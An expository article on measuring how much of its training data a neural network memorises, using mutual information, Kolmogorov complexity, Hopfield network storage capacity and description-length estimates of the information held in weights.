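# Mutual information between training data and network weights as a measure of memorisation

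## Information in weights: the basic quantities

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until it does well on a set of examples. The resulting weights depend on those examples and so hold some information about them. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures this information in bits. Researchers use it to study how much of its training data a network has memorised.

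File sizes give a first idea of how much smaller a model is than its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a language model with 8 billion weights, or parameters, that takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). They put that text at about 7 terabytes, more than 200 times the size of the model. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public web dataset with the same number of tokens, fills 44 terabytes, which would make the ratio nearly 1,400. The ratio can be even higher for image models. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, quote Emad Mostaque, the former chief executive of Stability AI, as saying that a hundred terabytes of images went into making Stable Diffusion, a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes.

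So the weights can't contain all of the data as it stood on disk. File sizes are a poor guide to how much they do contain, because text is repetitive and takes up far more space than its content requires, and a large file of weights may hold very little about any particular document. A better answer needs a unit that excludes both the redundancy in the text and the space in the weights that holds nothing about the data.

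### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied the unit. The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain an observer is about X before seeing it. If outcome x has probability p(x), then

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

The entropy of N equally likely outcomes is log₂ N bits, so a fair coin has one bit of entropy and a symbol drawn uniformly from a 32-letter teletype alphabet has five. A certain outcome has zero entropy. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) prefer a practical interpretation of entropy as, to within one bit, the average length of the shortest binary messages that could report the outcome.

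Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once the observer knows Y. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Mutual information, I(X; Y), is never negative and is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. It is also symmetric, so learning Y reduces an observer's uncertainty about X as much as learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y when the observer already knows a third quantity, Z.

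Now let D be the dataset and W the weights. Suppose a learner sees ten random strings of 100 bits each, so that H(D) is 1,000 bits. Its training rule copies the first three strings into the weights and throws the other seven away. Someone who reads the weights is still uncertain about 700 bits, and I(W; D) is therefore 300 bits. (A learner that kept 30 bits of every string would also score 300, without holding a single complete string.)

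The information in the weights about the training data can't exceed the entropy of the weights, which can't exceed the length of the file. For the 32-gigabyte model, that limit is 256 billion bits, or 32 per parameter. This bound is loose. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, and whatever remains of that randomness adds entropy to the weights but no information about the data. Recent measurements on language models give a few bits per parameter.

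### From the source of the data to the model's outputs

Training is one link in a chain:

distribution → dataset → weights → outputs.

The distribution is a probabilistic description of whatever produced the data, such as all the text that people might have put on the web. The dataset is one draw from it. A training algorithm turns the dataset into weights, and a decoding procedure uses the weights to generate text. Lemley and Cooper distinguish the weights from the decoding procedure. The weights determine a probability for every possible next token, and the decoding procedure then picks the most probable token or draws one at random. Random draws make the outputs vary between runs, but they carry no information about the training data.

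The data processing inequality applies to any chain of this kind. If C depends on A only through B, then C can't hold more information about A than B does. For the last two links it gives

I(D; outputs) ≤ I(D; W).

In the example of the ten strings, no prompt or other method can extract more than 300 bits about the dataset from the weights. A company's filters between its model and the public are further processing, so they can lower this figure but not raise it. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, use the same inequality to show that weights can't hold more information about the world than about the training data, since the data is their only source of information about the world.

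All this assumes that the data can reach the output only through the weights. It can also get there through a web search, or through a prompt that already contains part of the document. Such prompts are common because researchers often test a model by giving it the opening of a training text. *Towards Differential Relational Privacy and its use in Question Answering* (2022) subtracts the information that the prompt alone provides, such as what a person's name reveals about their telephone number. The paper divides the rest into the information that the weights hold about the number without any context, and the further information that the name makes available. The second term matters for privacy because a list of telephone numbers is much less harmful without their owners' names.

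A single output usually reveals much less about the dataset than the ceiling allows. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) studies the step from trained model to output in diffusion models, which generate a sample by removing noise step by step. It measures the mutual information between the trained model and one sample from it. By the data processing inequality, the sample can't reveal more than this about the dataset. Mutual information is extremely hard to compute in most settings, but the paper gives a tractable expression for the rate at which it changes during generation, and adds up that rate over the whole process.

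### Excess memorisation

I(W; D) measures all the information the weights contain about the data, including what the network was supposed to learn. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains a request for 2^100 and its 31-digit answer. A model that later produces those digits may have stored them, or it may have learned to multiply, in which case it would have got the answer right without seeing that text.

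Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, separate the two with an imaginary observer who knows the distribution P completely but hasn't seen the dataset. Their measure is I(W; D | P), the amount that this observer would still learn about the dataset by reading the weights. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, call it excess memorisation and give it a second form:

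I(W; D | P) = I(W; D) − I(W; P).

The weights W depend on P only through the dataset D, so once D is known, P gives no further information about W. The information that W holds about D and P together is therefore I(W; D). By the chain rule, this joint information also equals I(W; P) + I(W; D | P), so I(W; D) = I(W; P) + I(W; D | P). Morris and colleagues call their version of I(W; D | P) "unintended memorisation".

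Suppose a data source writes arithmetic in one of 16 notations, all equally likely beforehand, and the training text also includes one random ten-digit telephone number. The notation carries 4 bits of information and the number about 33.2, so a network whose weights record both holds about 37.2 bits about its dataset. Subtracting the 4 bits about the distribution, which the network would also have learned from any other text from the same source, leaves an excess of 33.2 bits. A network that had learned only the notation would have an excess of zero, regardless of how well it did arithmetic.

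It is difficult to decide what belongs to P. Brown and colleagues treat P as a random draw from a known family of distributions, because a learner that knew P in advance could ignore the data, write down the best possible predictor and have no excess. Guo and Li instead describe the world that generates the data as two independent parts. One is structured knowledge, such as grammar and logic, and the other is "random facts", such as telephone numbers, which nobody can infer without having seen them. An observer who knew that whole world would already know the telephone numbers, so the weights' record of them would not count as excess in Brown and colleagues' sense. Guo and Li therefore measure memorised facts directly, as the mutual information between the weights and the set of facts.

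Neither choice is wrong, but a figure for excess memorisation means little unless we know which distribution was subtracted. Nobody can write down that distribution for a language model. For example, a celebrity's birthday that appears on thousands of web pages could reasonably count as part of the distribution or as excess memorisation.

Both kinds of knowledge in Guo and Li's division draw on the same limited supply of bits, so bits used for grammar are unavailable for random facts such as telephone numbers. Guo and Li expect grammar to come first, because it does more to improve the model's predictions. On their account, the room left for random facts is far smaller than the number of parameters would suggest.

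### Averages and single cases

The mutual information I(W; D) is an average over all the datasets that the distribution could have produced and all the ways training could have gone, so an auditor with one dataset and one model can't calculate it from the definition. For example, the research institute Ai2 released its Olmo 3 language models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, in November 2025, and according to Ai2 (2025) it has also published the whole 5.9-trillion-token dataset behind them. An auditor with all of this would still need to know what other datasets were possible, how probable each was, and what weights each would have led to. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, raises this objection to information-theoretic measures in general, because they treat the weights as a random variable, while training in practice usually yields one set of weights.

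Mutual information is an average, and a single case can differ widely from it. Suppose a learner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of copying all ten strings from the earlier example into its weights on any training run, and otherwise stores nothing. Its mutual information is one bit. That describes the procedure fairly, but it understates the exposure of anyone whose data was in a run that copied the strings, where the weights hold all 1,000 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a particular observation can even leave an observer more uncertain than before, so that the "information" it gives is negative, although the average never is.

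The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had a related complaint about Shannon's theory in the 1960s. He wrote that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he did not see how they would apply to the information in a novel. His alternative, which Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin reached independently, does not use probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because adding a translator lets a program written in one language run in another. A million digits of π have low complexity, since a short program generates them. Random strings almost never have low complexity. At most one 100-bit string in a thousand has a program ten bits shorter than the string itself.

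The conditional version, K(D | W), is the length of the shortest program that prints the dataset when given the weights as an additional input. Apart from small corrections, these particular weights hold K(D) − K(D | W) bits of information about this particular dataset. For the learner that copied three strings out of ten, this is again about 300 bits. For the erratic learner, it is about 1,000 bits in the unlucky run and about zero in the others, and an auditor would want these per-run figures.

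Grünwald and Vitányi show that the two theories agree on average, up to an error that depends on how complicated the probability distribution is. The error is negligible for coin tosses but may not be negligible for the distribution of web text, if such a distribution exists.

Kolmogorov complexity is provably uncomputable in general, but any working compressor gives an upper bound on the complexity K(x) of a string x. Morris and colleagues estimate memorisation this way, using the language model itself as part of the compressor. However, the quantity of interest is a difference between two complexities, and subtracting one upper bound from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on that difference. This problem remains for ordinary text but largely disappears for random strings, because the first complexity is known to be almost exactly the length of the data.

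### Extraction, membership inference and differential privacy

Much of the research on memorisation studies extraction, which means getting a language model to generate text from its training data, rather than counting bits. Lemley and Cooper describe memorisation as a property of the model and extraction as the way people observe it, because hardly anyone can find a given document by looking at the weights. But Morris and colleagues note that a suitable prompt can make a language model produce almost any string, so an output that matches the training data doesn't prove memorisation by itself.

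Membership inference is a narrower task. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) defines it as deciding whether a given record was in a given model's training data. The attacker already has the record, so the yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information. Learning this can still cause harm, for example if the dataset consists of patients with a particular disease.

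Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a set factor. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) observes that privacy guarantees usually concern the algorithm, whereas memorisation concerns what a trained model has retained. Differential privacy nevertheless limits the mutual information between the training data and the weights. If the factor is two and the records are independent of one another, the weights hold on average at most one bit about each record.

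These definitions leave open how many bits about the training data an actual network's weights hold, how many of those bits someone could recover, and whose data they describe.

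## 1982–1988: how many patterns a Hopfield network can store

In the 1980s, physicists and engineers worked out how much one very simple kind of network can store. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that returns a whole stored item when given part of it, such as a full journal reference from one author's name and the year. Thériault (2025), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, points out that Hopfield's networks are simple enough to analyse exactly and still show some of the most puzzling behaviour of modern ones.

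### The Hebb rule and recall

A Hopfield network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 0 and 1, but noted that ±1 doubles the storage at a given accuracy.) A pattern is a list of N such values, for example the pixels of a black-and-white image. Each pair of units i and j has a weight w_ij, which is the same in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. To store P patterns ξ¹, …, ξᴾ, the Hebb rule sets

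w_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ.

Each pattern therefore raises the weight between two units that have the same value in it and lowers the weight between two units that have different values. The rule is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two brain cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps make the other fire.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from some state and updates its units one at a time. Each unit's new value is the sign of its input, which is the sum of the other units' values, each multiplied by the connecting weight.

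Take five units and the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1). Leaving out the factor 1/N, the first unit's weights to the other four are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Now flip the first unit, so that the network starts at (−1, +1, −1, +1, −1). The first unit's input is

(+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = 4,

which is positive, so the unit flips back to +1. The other four units all have inputs with the correct sign and stay as they are. The network has recovered the pattern, although the corrupted copy already contained four of its five values.

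Hopfield compared this process to a ball rolling into a valley. He gave every state S of the network an energy,

E = −Σ_{i<j} w_ij S_i S_j,

which is −2 for the corrupted copy and −10 for the stored pattern. Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a short proof that no update ever raises the energy. A unit changes only if its value and its input have opposite signs, and the change then lowers the energy by twice the size of the input. The network has finitely many states, so it must eventually settle in one that no update changes.

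Reversing all five signs of the pattern gives another pattern with an energy of −10. The reversed pattern would have produced the same ten weights, because reversing both signs in a product doesn't change it. If the pattern came from five fair coin tosses, the weights hold only four of its five bits, because they can't distinguish the pattern from its reverse.

### Signal, noise and the 0.138 limit

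With more than one pattern in the weights, the patterns interfere. Suppose all P patterns are independent lists of coin tosses, and put the network exactly in the first one. Multiplying unit i's input h_i by the value the unit should have gives

ξ_i¹ h_i = (N − 1)/N + (1/N) Σ_{μ≥2} Σ_{j≠i} ξ_i¹ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ ξ_j¹.

The first term is the signal from the wanted pattern, and it is close to 1. The second is noise from all the others. It adds up (P − 1)(N − 1) products, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and divides by N, so its mean is zero and its variance is about P/N. In a large network the noise follows a Gaussian bell curve. The unit flips to the wrong value if the noise is below −1, which has probability

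½ [1 − erf(√(N/2P))],

where erf is the error function, a standard integral of the bell curve. NUS's *Memory Capacity*, a set of course notes, tabulates the result: 0.1% of units flip wrongly at 0.105 patterns per unit, 0.36% at 0.138 and 1% at 0.185.

These figures rise smoothly, with no sign of a limit. But they describe only the first round of updates. Each unit that flips wrongly weakens the signal to the others and adds to their noise, which can make more of them flip. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated where this process ends. Let α be P/N, and let m be the overlap between the network's final state and the wanted pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for chance. The overlap has to satisfy

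m = erf(m / √(2αr)),

where αr is the variance of the noise once the errors have had their effect. Below about 0.138 patterns per unit this equation has a solution with m close to 1. Above it the only solution is m = 0. At the limit itself m is still 0.967, which means that only about 1.5% of the recalled bits are wrong, so recall goes from nearly perfect to useless with a few more patterns.

The calculation relies on the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that Komlos and Paturi (1988) describe as nonrigorous. Amit and colleagues thought the exact threshold might be slightly higher. Hopfield had already found a similar threshold in simulations. In a network of 100 units, 5 patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half settled into states with fewer than 5 wrong bits, and the rest settled into quite different states. The Gaussian approximation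 was rough at that size. For 10 patterns, it predicted that about 40% would have no errors, while the simulation gave 60%.

Storing too many patterns in a Hopfield network makes it lose all of them, old and new. Hopfield tried capping the weights, so that a weight already at +3 could not increase further. With capped weights, the network can still recall the patterns it was trained on most recently, but it loses the early ones.

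Recall without any errors requires storing far fewer patterns. The chance of a wrong bit shrinks roughly like e^(−N/2P). Each pattern has N bits, so for most patterns to be recalled perfectly, this chance must be below about 1/N, which gives P < N/(2 ln N). For every bit of every pattern to be right, it must be below about 1/N², which halves the limit to N/(4 ln N). *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987), by Robert McEliece and colleagues, proved both limits with methods from coding theory. For 1,000 units, the formulas give about 72 and 36 patterns, compared with 138 when a few errors are acceptable.

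### Bits per weight

A network of 1,000 units has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 distinct weights. At its capacity limit it stores 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 138,000 bits, which is about 0.28 bits per weight. If 1.5% of the recalled bits are wrong and their positions are unknown, each recalled bit gives only about 0.89 bits of information about the stored pattern, and the total falls to about 0.25 bits per weight.

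Hopfield made a similar count in 1982 for a cruder network, in which he replaced each weight with its sign. The roughly N²/2 weights could then hold at most one bit each. He found that they stored about N²/8 bits, again a quarter of a bit per weight. Under the error-free limits, the number of bits per weight is lower and falls as the network grows, because the number of patterns per unit is inversely proportional to ln N.

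### Why the learning rule matters

The Hebb rule adds up products without ever checking whether recall works. A rule that does check can store much more, and an older result gives the best that any rule could do for a single unit. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, studied a unit with d adjustable weights that answers yes or no according to the sign of its input. Given n input patterns, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign yes or no to them. As long as no d of the patterns are linearly dependent, some choice of weights produces exactly

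2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} C(n − 1, k)

of these assignments, where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. For two weights and four patterns that is 8 out of 16. The proportion is always exactly half when n = 2d, and for large d it drops sharply there: the unit can learn almost any random assignment of fewer than 2d answers and almost none of more. Each random answer is one bit, so the capacity is 2 bits per weight. It counts only the answers, since the unit receives the input patterns from outside and doesn't have to store them.

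In a Hopfield network, every unit is a threshold unit of this kind. Its inputs are the values of the other units, and its correct output is its own value in the pattern. In 1987 and 1988, Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit with a different method, calculating how much of the space of possible weights stores every pattern correctly and how fast that share shrinks as patterns are added. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989), by Marc Mézard, gives her result as 2N random patterns and notes that good algorithms can reach it. Here the two directions of a connection need separate weights, so a network of 1,000 units has 999,000 weights and can hold 2,000 patterns.

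| Learning rule and standard of recall | Patterns in 1,000 units | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb rule, about 1.5% of bits wrong | 138 | 0.28 (0.25 after errors) |
| Hebb rule, most patterns exact | 72 | 0.14 |
| Hebb rule, every pattern exact | 36 | 0.07 |
| Best possible weights, every pattern stable | 2,000 | 2 |

In the last row, a pattern only has to be stable, which means that the network stays in it once there. At Gardner's limit, the network isn't guaranteed to return to the pattern from a corrupted copy, so recovering one bit of a 1,000-bit pattern might require the other 999 to be correct.

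The gain comes from weights that cancel the interference between patterns. One way to find them is to go through the patterns repeatedly and adjust the weights of any unit that gives the wrong answer. Cover notes that this procedure always succeeds in a finite number of steps if suitable weights exist. Venkatesh and Psaltis (1989), in *Capacities in Associative Neural Networks*, instead constructed the whole weight matrix to have a chosen set of eigenvalues. Their network could store a number of patterns proportional to N, whereas one trained with the Hebb rule can store N/(4 log N) without errors. A network's capacity therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on its number of weights. The few bits per parameter that researchers have measured in language models are likewise specific to the training procedures used.

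All of these limits except the counting formula assume random data. Hopfield defended the assumption by arguing that an efficient code makes any information look random. But patterns in raw images and text resemble one another, so the interference no longer averages to zero, and a pattern of 1,000 values carries fewer than 1,000 bits. If the network must be able to store any set of patterns, however awkward, it can make at most N stable, according to *Information capacity of the Hopfield model* (1985). At the other extreme, *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* reports networks that store exponentially many patterns of a special kind after training on a tiny share of them. Because most of those patterns were never in the training data, the weights describe the whole class (the "distribution", in the terms used for excess memorisation) and contain very little about the particular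 examples.

### Reading the connections directly

The 0.138 limit concerns what the network can recall by its own updates, and the mutual information between patterns and weights doesn't collapse there. The Hebb rule involves no randomness, so the information in the weights about the patterns is simply the entropy of the weights. Storing another random pattern adds an independent random quantity to them, which can't lower their entropy. A network of 1,000 units with 200 patterns can't recall any of them, yet its weights hold at least as many bits about its data as they did at 138. (Formulas for the mutual information itself, in Hopfield networks with continuous values, came only in the 2020s.)

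Some of those bits are easy to use. Anyone with an exact copy of the weights can calculate the 200-dimensional space that contains all the stored patterns and their weighted sums. A stored pattern lies entirely inside this space, whereas a new random pattern has on average only a fifth of its squared length there. This difference is enough for membership inference on any candidate pattern. Recovering the patterns without a candidate is harder, because many different sets of directions span the same space.

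Neuroscientists have a practical reason to try to reconstruct stored patterns from the weights, since they can now map the connections in pieces of brain tissue and would like to know what those connections store. Goldt, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity*, distinguish this task from recall, which needs a starting state that already resembles the pattern. In their model, the Hebb rule sets the weights, then random noise distorts them and all the negative ones become zero. The noise is much larger than one pattern's contribution to any single weight. Their algorithm combines the evidence from all the weights with prior knowledge, including the number of patterns and how likely each value in a pattern is.

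For a single pattern of random ±1 values, the algorithm does better than guessing up to a critical level of noise, beyond which no method can. Goldt and colleagues set the noise at a fifth of the critical level in a network of 1,000 units and increased the number of patterns. The algorithm succeeded in all twenty runs with 25 patterns, in at least half the runs with 33, and in none with 36. The experiment shows that patterns can be recovered from badly damaged weights without any cue. It doesn't show that more patterns can be recovered this way than the network itself can recall, because these figures are well below 138. In larger networks the number of recoverable patterns grew more slowly than the number of units, and Goldt and colleagues left open whether a better method could recover a number proportional to N.

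Someone who can run the network but can't see its weights could start it from random states and note where it settles. This may find some of the patterns if the network stores only a few, but Goldt and colleagues expect that finding them all would take exponentially many attempts if the number stored is proportional to N.

They also found signs of a gap between the information in the weights and what anyone could extract from them. When only 5% of a pattern's values were non-zero, over a range of noise levels the algorithm recovered the pattern if it started from the right answer but not from a random guess. The weights still contained some information about the pattern, but probably no algorithm could recover the pattern from them in a reasonable time.

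## 1993–2021: the weights as a message, and Gaussian estimates of its length

The contents of a Hopfield network are fairly easy to count because the Hebb rule is a single formula. Most later networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each lower the error slightly, and no simple formula connects their final weights to the data. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, asked how long a message must be to convey the weights.

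### Sending a network

Suppose a sender has a set of training inputs and the correct output for each, while a receiver has only the inputs. The sender could transmit the outputs directly, or train a network on the data and transmit its weights, along with a correction wherever the network's output is wrong. The receiver then recovers the outputs by running the network on each input and applying the corrections. A network that has memorised the outputs needs almost no corrections, but its weights take a long message to send. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed, the best network is the one for which the weights and corrections together take the shortest message.

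Sending every weight with the same number of digits wastes bits, because some weights can change a lot without affecting the predictions. Hinton and van Camp therefore gave each weight a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value, and training adjusted its mean and variance. A noisy weight, meaning one with a large variance, takes fewer bits to send.

The saving comes from "bits-back" coding, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to work by Wallace in 1990. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a distribution R for the weight, known as the prior. Training then gives the sender a different distribution, Q. The sender uses random bits to pick one value w from Q, to within a fine tolerance t, and transmits it in a code based on R, which takes −log₂[t R(w)] bits. Once the weights and corrections have arrived, the receiver knows the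 whole training set and can repeat the training, obtain Q and work out which random bits led to w. There were −log₂[t Q(w)] of these bits on average, and since the receiver now has them too, they don't count towards the cost of the weight. The tolerance cancels, and the average net cost is

KL(Q ‖ R) = ∫ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w) / R(w)] dw.

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from R. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

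Hinton and van Camp tried the method on a network that predicts how effective a peptide molecule is from 128 numbers describing it. The network had 521 weights and was trained on only 105 cases. After ordinary training, its squared error on 420 new molecules was 97% of the error from guessing the average. With noisy weights and a penalty on their description length, the figure fell to 29%, compared with 32% for a carefully tuned penalty on large weights. But a network that did no better than guessing the average had the shortest total message. Hinton and van Camp called this a serious embarrassment for the principle or for their way of describing weights.

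### The cost of one weight

For a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a trained weight with mean μ and noise variance s², the divergence in bits is

KL = log₂(1/s) + (s² + μ² − 1) / (2 ln 2).

A trained weight of 0.5 with a noise variance of 0.01, and so a standard deviation s of 0.1, takes 3.32 − 0.53 = 2.79 bits to send. With a variance of 0.0001, s is 0.01 and the weight takes 6.64 − 0.54 = 6.10 bits. The difference is about 3.3 bits, the information in one decimal digit, because noise that is ten times narrower requires the message to specify the weight to one more digit. Each further digit adds another 3.3 bits, so the total grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

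This is the cost for one dataset. Averaging it over all the datasets that the source could have produced connects it to mutual information. Let Q_D be the distribution of the weights after training on dataset D, and let M be the distribution of the weights over all datasets and training runs together. Then

average of KL(Q_D ‖ R) = I(W; D) + KL(M ‖ R).

The last term is never negative, so the average message is at least as long as the mutual information. Achille, Paolini and Soatto prove this in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019), and Guo and Li note that the two are equal only if the prior R is M itself. The mutual information is therefore the average length of the message when the weights are sent with the best possible prior.

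The addition can make up most of the total. Suppose a weight's trained value has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 across datasets, and the noise variance is also 0.01. The mutual information is then ½ log₂(1 + 0.01/0.01), or half a bit, but the average message under the standard prior is 2.8 bits. The other 2.3 bits encode the fact that the weight is near 0.5, which is true whatever the dataset. Using M as the prior would remove them, but finding M for a large network would require training it on a great many alternative datasets.

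The mutual information also grows without limit as the noise shrinks, since in this example it is ½ log₂(1 + 0.01/s²). A deterministic network with continuous weights can therefore have infinite mutual information with its data, provided the data also have infinite entropy, as exact real-valued measurements do. Text and digital images have finite entropy, which caps the mutual information but doesn't make the figure much more useful. If training involves no randomness and every possible dataset leads to different weights, even in the thousandth decimal place, then the weights identify the dataset completely and I(W; D) equals H(D). This can happen even in a network with a single weight. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describe a similar problem with activations, the values that a network's units take in response to an input.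 Getting a finite figure there generally requires rounding, added noise or some other modelling choice.

### Random labels and true labels

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) used information in the weights to explain why a network that can memorise its training set usually learns something more general. It split the training loss of an image classifier into several terms. Only the term for excess memorisation of the training labels is negative, so a network can lower its loss by memorising. The paper counteracted this by adding a penalty to the loss equal to β times the information in the weights.

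For random labels, the value of β above which the penalty should prevent memorisation can be calculated exactly. With ten possible labels, a network that can only guess has a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Memorising one label removes 2.30 nats of loss and adds 2.30 nats of information to the weights, which the penalty multiplies by β. Memorising therefore lowers the total exactly when β is below 1, however many images there are.

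Achille and Soatto tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a small version of the image-recognition network AlexNet. They couldn't compute the mutual information, so they penalised a divergence of the kind above. With random labels, the network switched sharply from memorising everything to memorising nothing near β = 1, for various dataset sizes. Two other types of network, trained on 10,000 images, switched at similar values. With true labels, the network could still fit the data over a wide range of β above 1, because what it learned from one photograph of a cat also helped it with others. The information needed to fit random labels grew in proportion to the number of images, whereas for true labels it levelled off.

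In a further experiment they fixed β at 0.1 and replaced a growing share of the true labels on 30,000 images with random ones. The information in the weights rose with the share of random labels. With all the labels random, it was about 3 nats per image higher than with true labels, or roughly 130,000 bits in total. The labels contain 2.30 nats each, or about 100,000 bits in total. The excess could come from the looseness of the bound, or from information about the images that the network needs to tell them apart. The two totals are still close enough to suggest that the method detects memorisation. But the agreement applies only to the difference between training runs, because the formula for each run includes an arbitrary constant.

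In *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019) propose a way to separate learning from memorisation without assuming anything about the distribution behind the data. They plot the lowest loss a model can reach against the complexity it is allowed. While there is shared structure left to find, each additional nat of complexity lowers the total loss by more than one nat. After that, the model can only memorise the remaining examples, and each additional nat lowers the loss by one nat. For random labels, the whole curve has this slope. The exact curve is uncomputable because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, so for real networks they substitute an estimate of the information in the weights. With this estimate, the predicted bend in the curve appears on common datasets.

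### Setting the noise by the curvature of the loss

*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* starts from a network that has already been through training and calculates how much noise its weights can tolerate. Suppose that shifting a weight by δ raises the training loss by hδ², so that h measures how sharply the loss curves. More noise raises the loss but shortens the message. With a prior variance of 1, the noise variance that minimises the loss plus β times the divergence is

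s² = β / (2h + β).

For β = 1, the two noise variances in the earlier example, 0.01 and 0.0001, correspond to h of about 50 and 5,000. A weight with no effect on the loss has h = 0, so its noise is as wide as the prior. Such a weight adds nothing to the message length if its mean is also zero.

A large network has too many weights for anyone to compute all the curvatures and their interactions directly. Achille and colleagues instead use Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weights alters the probabilities the network assigns to each label. Fisher information closely approximates the curvature when the network predicts almost all its training examples correctly. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, total Fisher information was higher when the training data included more of the ten classes, as expected if it tracks how much there was to learn.

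They also compared the Gaussian estimate with the mutual information in a model small enough to allow both. The model had one adjustable parameter and had to estimate the mean of 100 random numbers. They designed it so that many parameter values gave the same answer, some in sharp valleys of the loss and others in flat ones, as in a large network. Repeating the training over many datasets gave them M, the distribution that is out of reach for real networks. The mutual information was about 4 nats. The Gaussian estimate was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats, even with the best Gaussian prior. Both figures fell when training became more random, so the estimate got the direction right while being wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (The 4 nats also depend on a choice of Gaussian noise, since without any noise the parameter would have the problem of infinite precision.)

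Another of their formulas bears more directly on whose data the weights hold. It approximates the mutual information by how far the final weights move when the dataset changes, relative to the noise that the curvature allows. As an illustration, they trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then replaced one training image and repeated the training with the same random choices. The two networks' weights differed little compared with the width of the noise, which suggests that the first network had not memorised the removed image. Unlike a total for the whole network, this comparison concerns a particular record, though it covered only one image in one easy task.

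### Infinitely wide networks

Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, measure information content without placing noise around a trained network. They use the probability p that a network with randomly drawn weights, as before training, classifies every training example correctly. The information content is then log₂(1/p) bits, which equals the divergence from the prior for a learner that draws random networks until one fits. This value may be far smaller than the number of weights, because many different settings of the weights can fit the data.

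Estimating p by trial and error would be hopeless for a large dataset. In an infinitely wide network, however, each output is a sum of infinitely many small random contributions, so the outputs on the n training examples follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Its covariances depend only on the network's architecture and the inputs. If the sign of the output gives the class, p is the probability that n correlated Gaussian variables all have the required signs. The region with those signs is an orthant, the n-dimensional equivalent of a quadrant.

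If the outputs for two images are uncorrelated, each of the four combinations of signs has probability ¼, so fitting both labels takes 2 bits. If the images are similar and their outputs have a correlation of 0.9, giving them the same label takes about 1.2 bits and giving them different labels about 3.8. Fitting n labels takes n bits if all the outputs are uncorrelated, which is pure memorisation. It takes one bit, however large n is, if the outputs agree perfectly within each class and are opposite between classes. For cases in between, there is usually no exact formula, and Bernstein and Yue derived an upper bound and an estimator based on random sampling.

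They used these figures to bound the error on new data, and compared the bounds with the performance of finite-width networks on three handwritten-digit tasks: separating zeros from ones, separating odd from even digits, and fitting labels set by coin tosses. The estimates ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty. The bounds were loose but useful for the first two tasks. For the coin-toss labels, the bound was worse than chance, as it should be when there is nothing to learn.

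Here the Gaussian assumption follows from a theorem about wide networks with random weights. But Bernstein and Yue's figure describes a typical network that fits the data, which may differ from the one gradient descent finds. It also takes the inputs as given, so it counts information about the labels but not anything the weights might reveal about the images. The images would usually matter more for privacy or copyright.

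### Where the Gaussian assumptions fail

Many of these estimates treat the weights as independent of one another. Suppose the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, both with a mean of zero, and that each can tolerate a noise variance of 0.01 by itself. Encoding the pair takes 5.2 bits with independent noise, but 3.1 bits if the noise can be correlated so that one weight rises when the other falls. Hinton and van Camp reported that David MacKay had found significant correlations of this kind after ordinary training. They hoped that training with independent noise would suppress them, but had not yet tested this.

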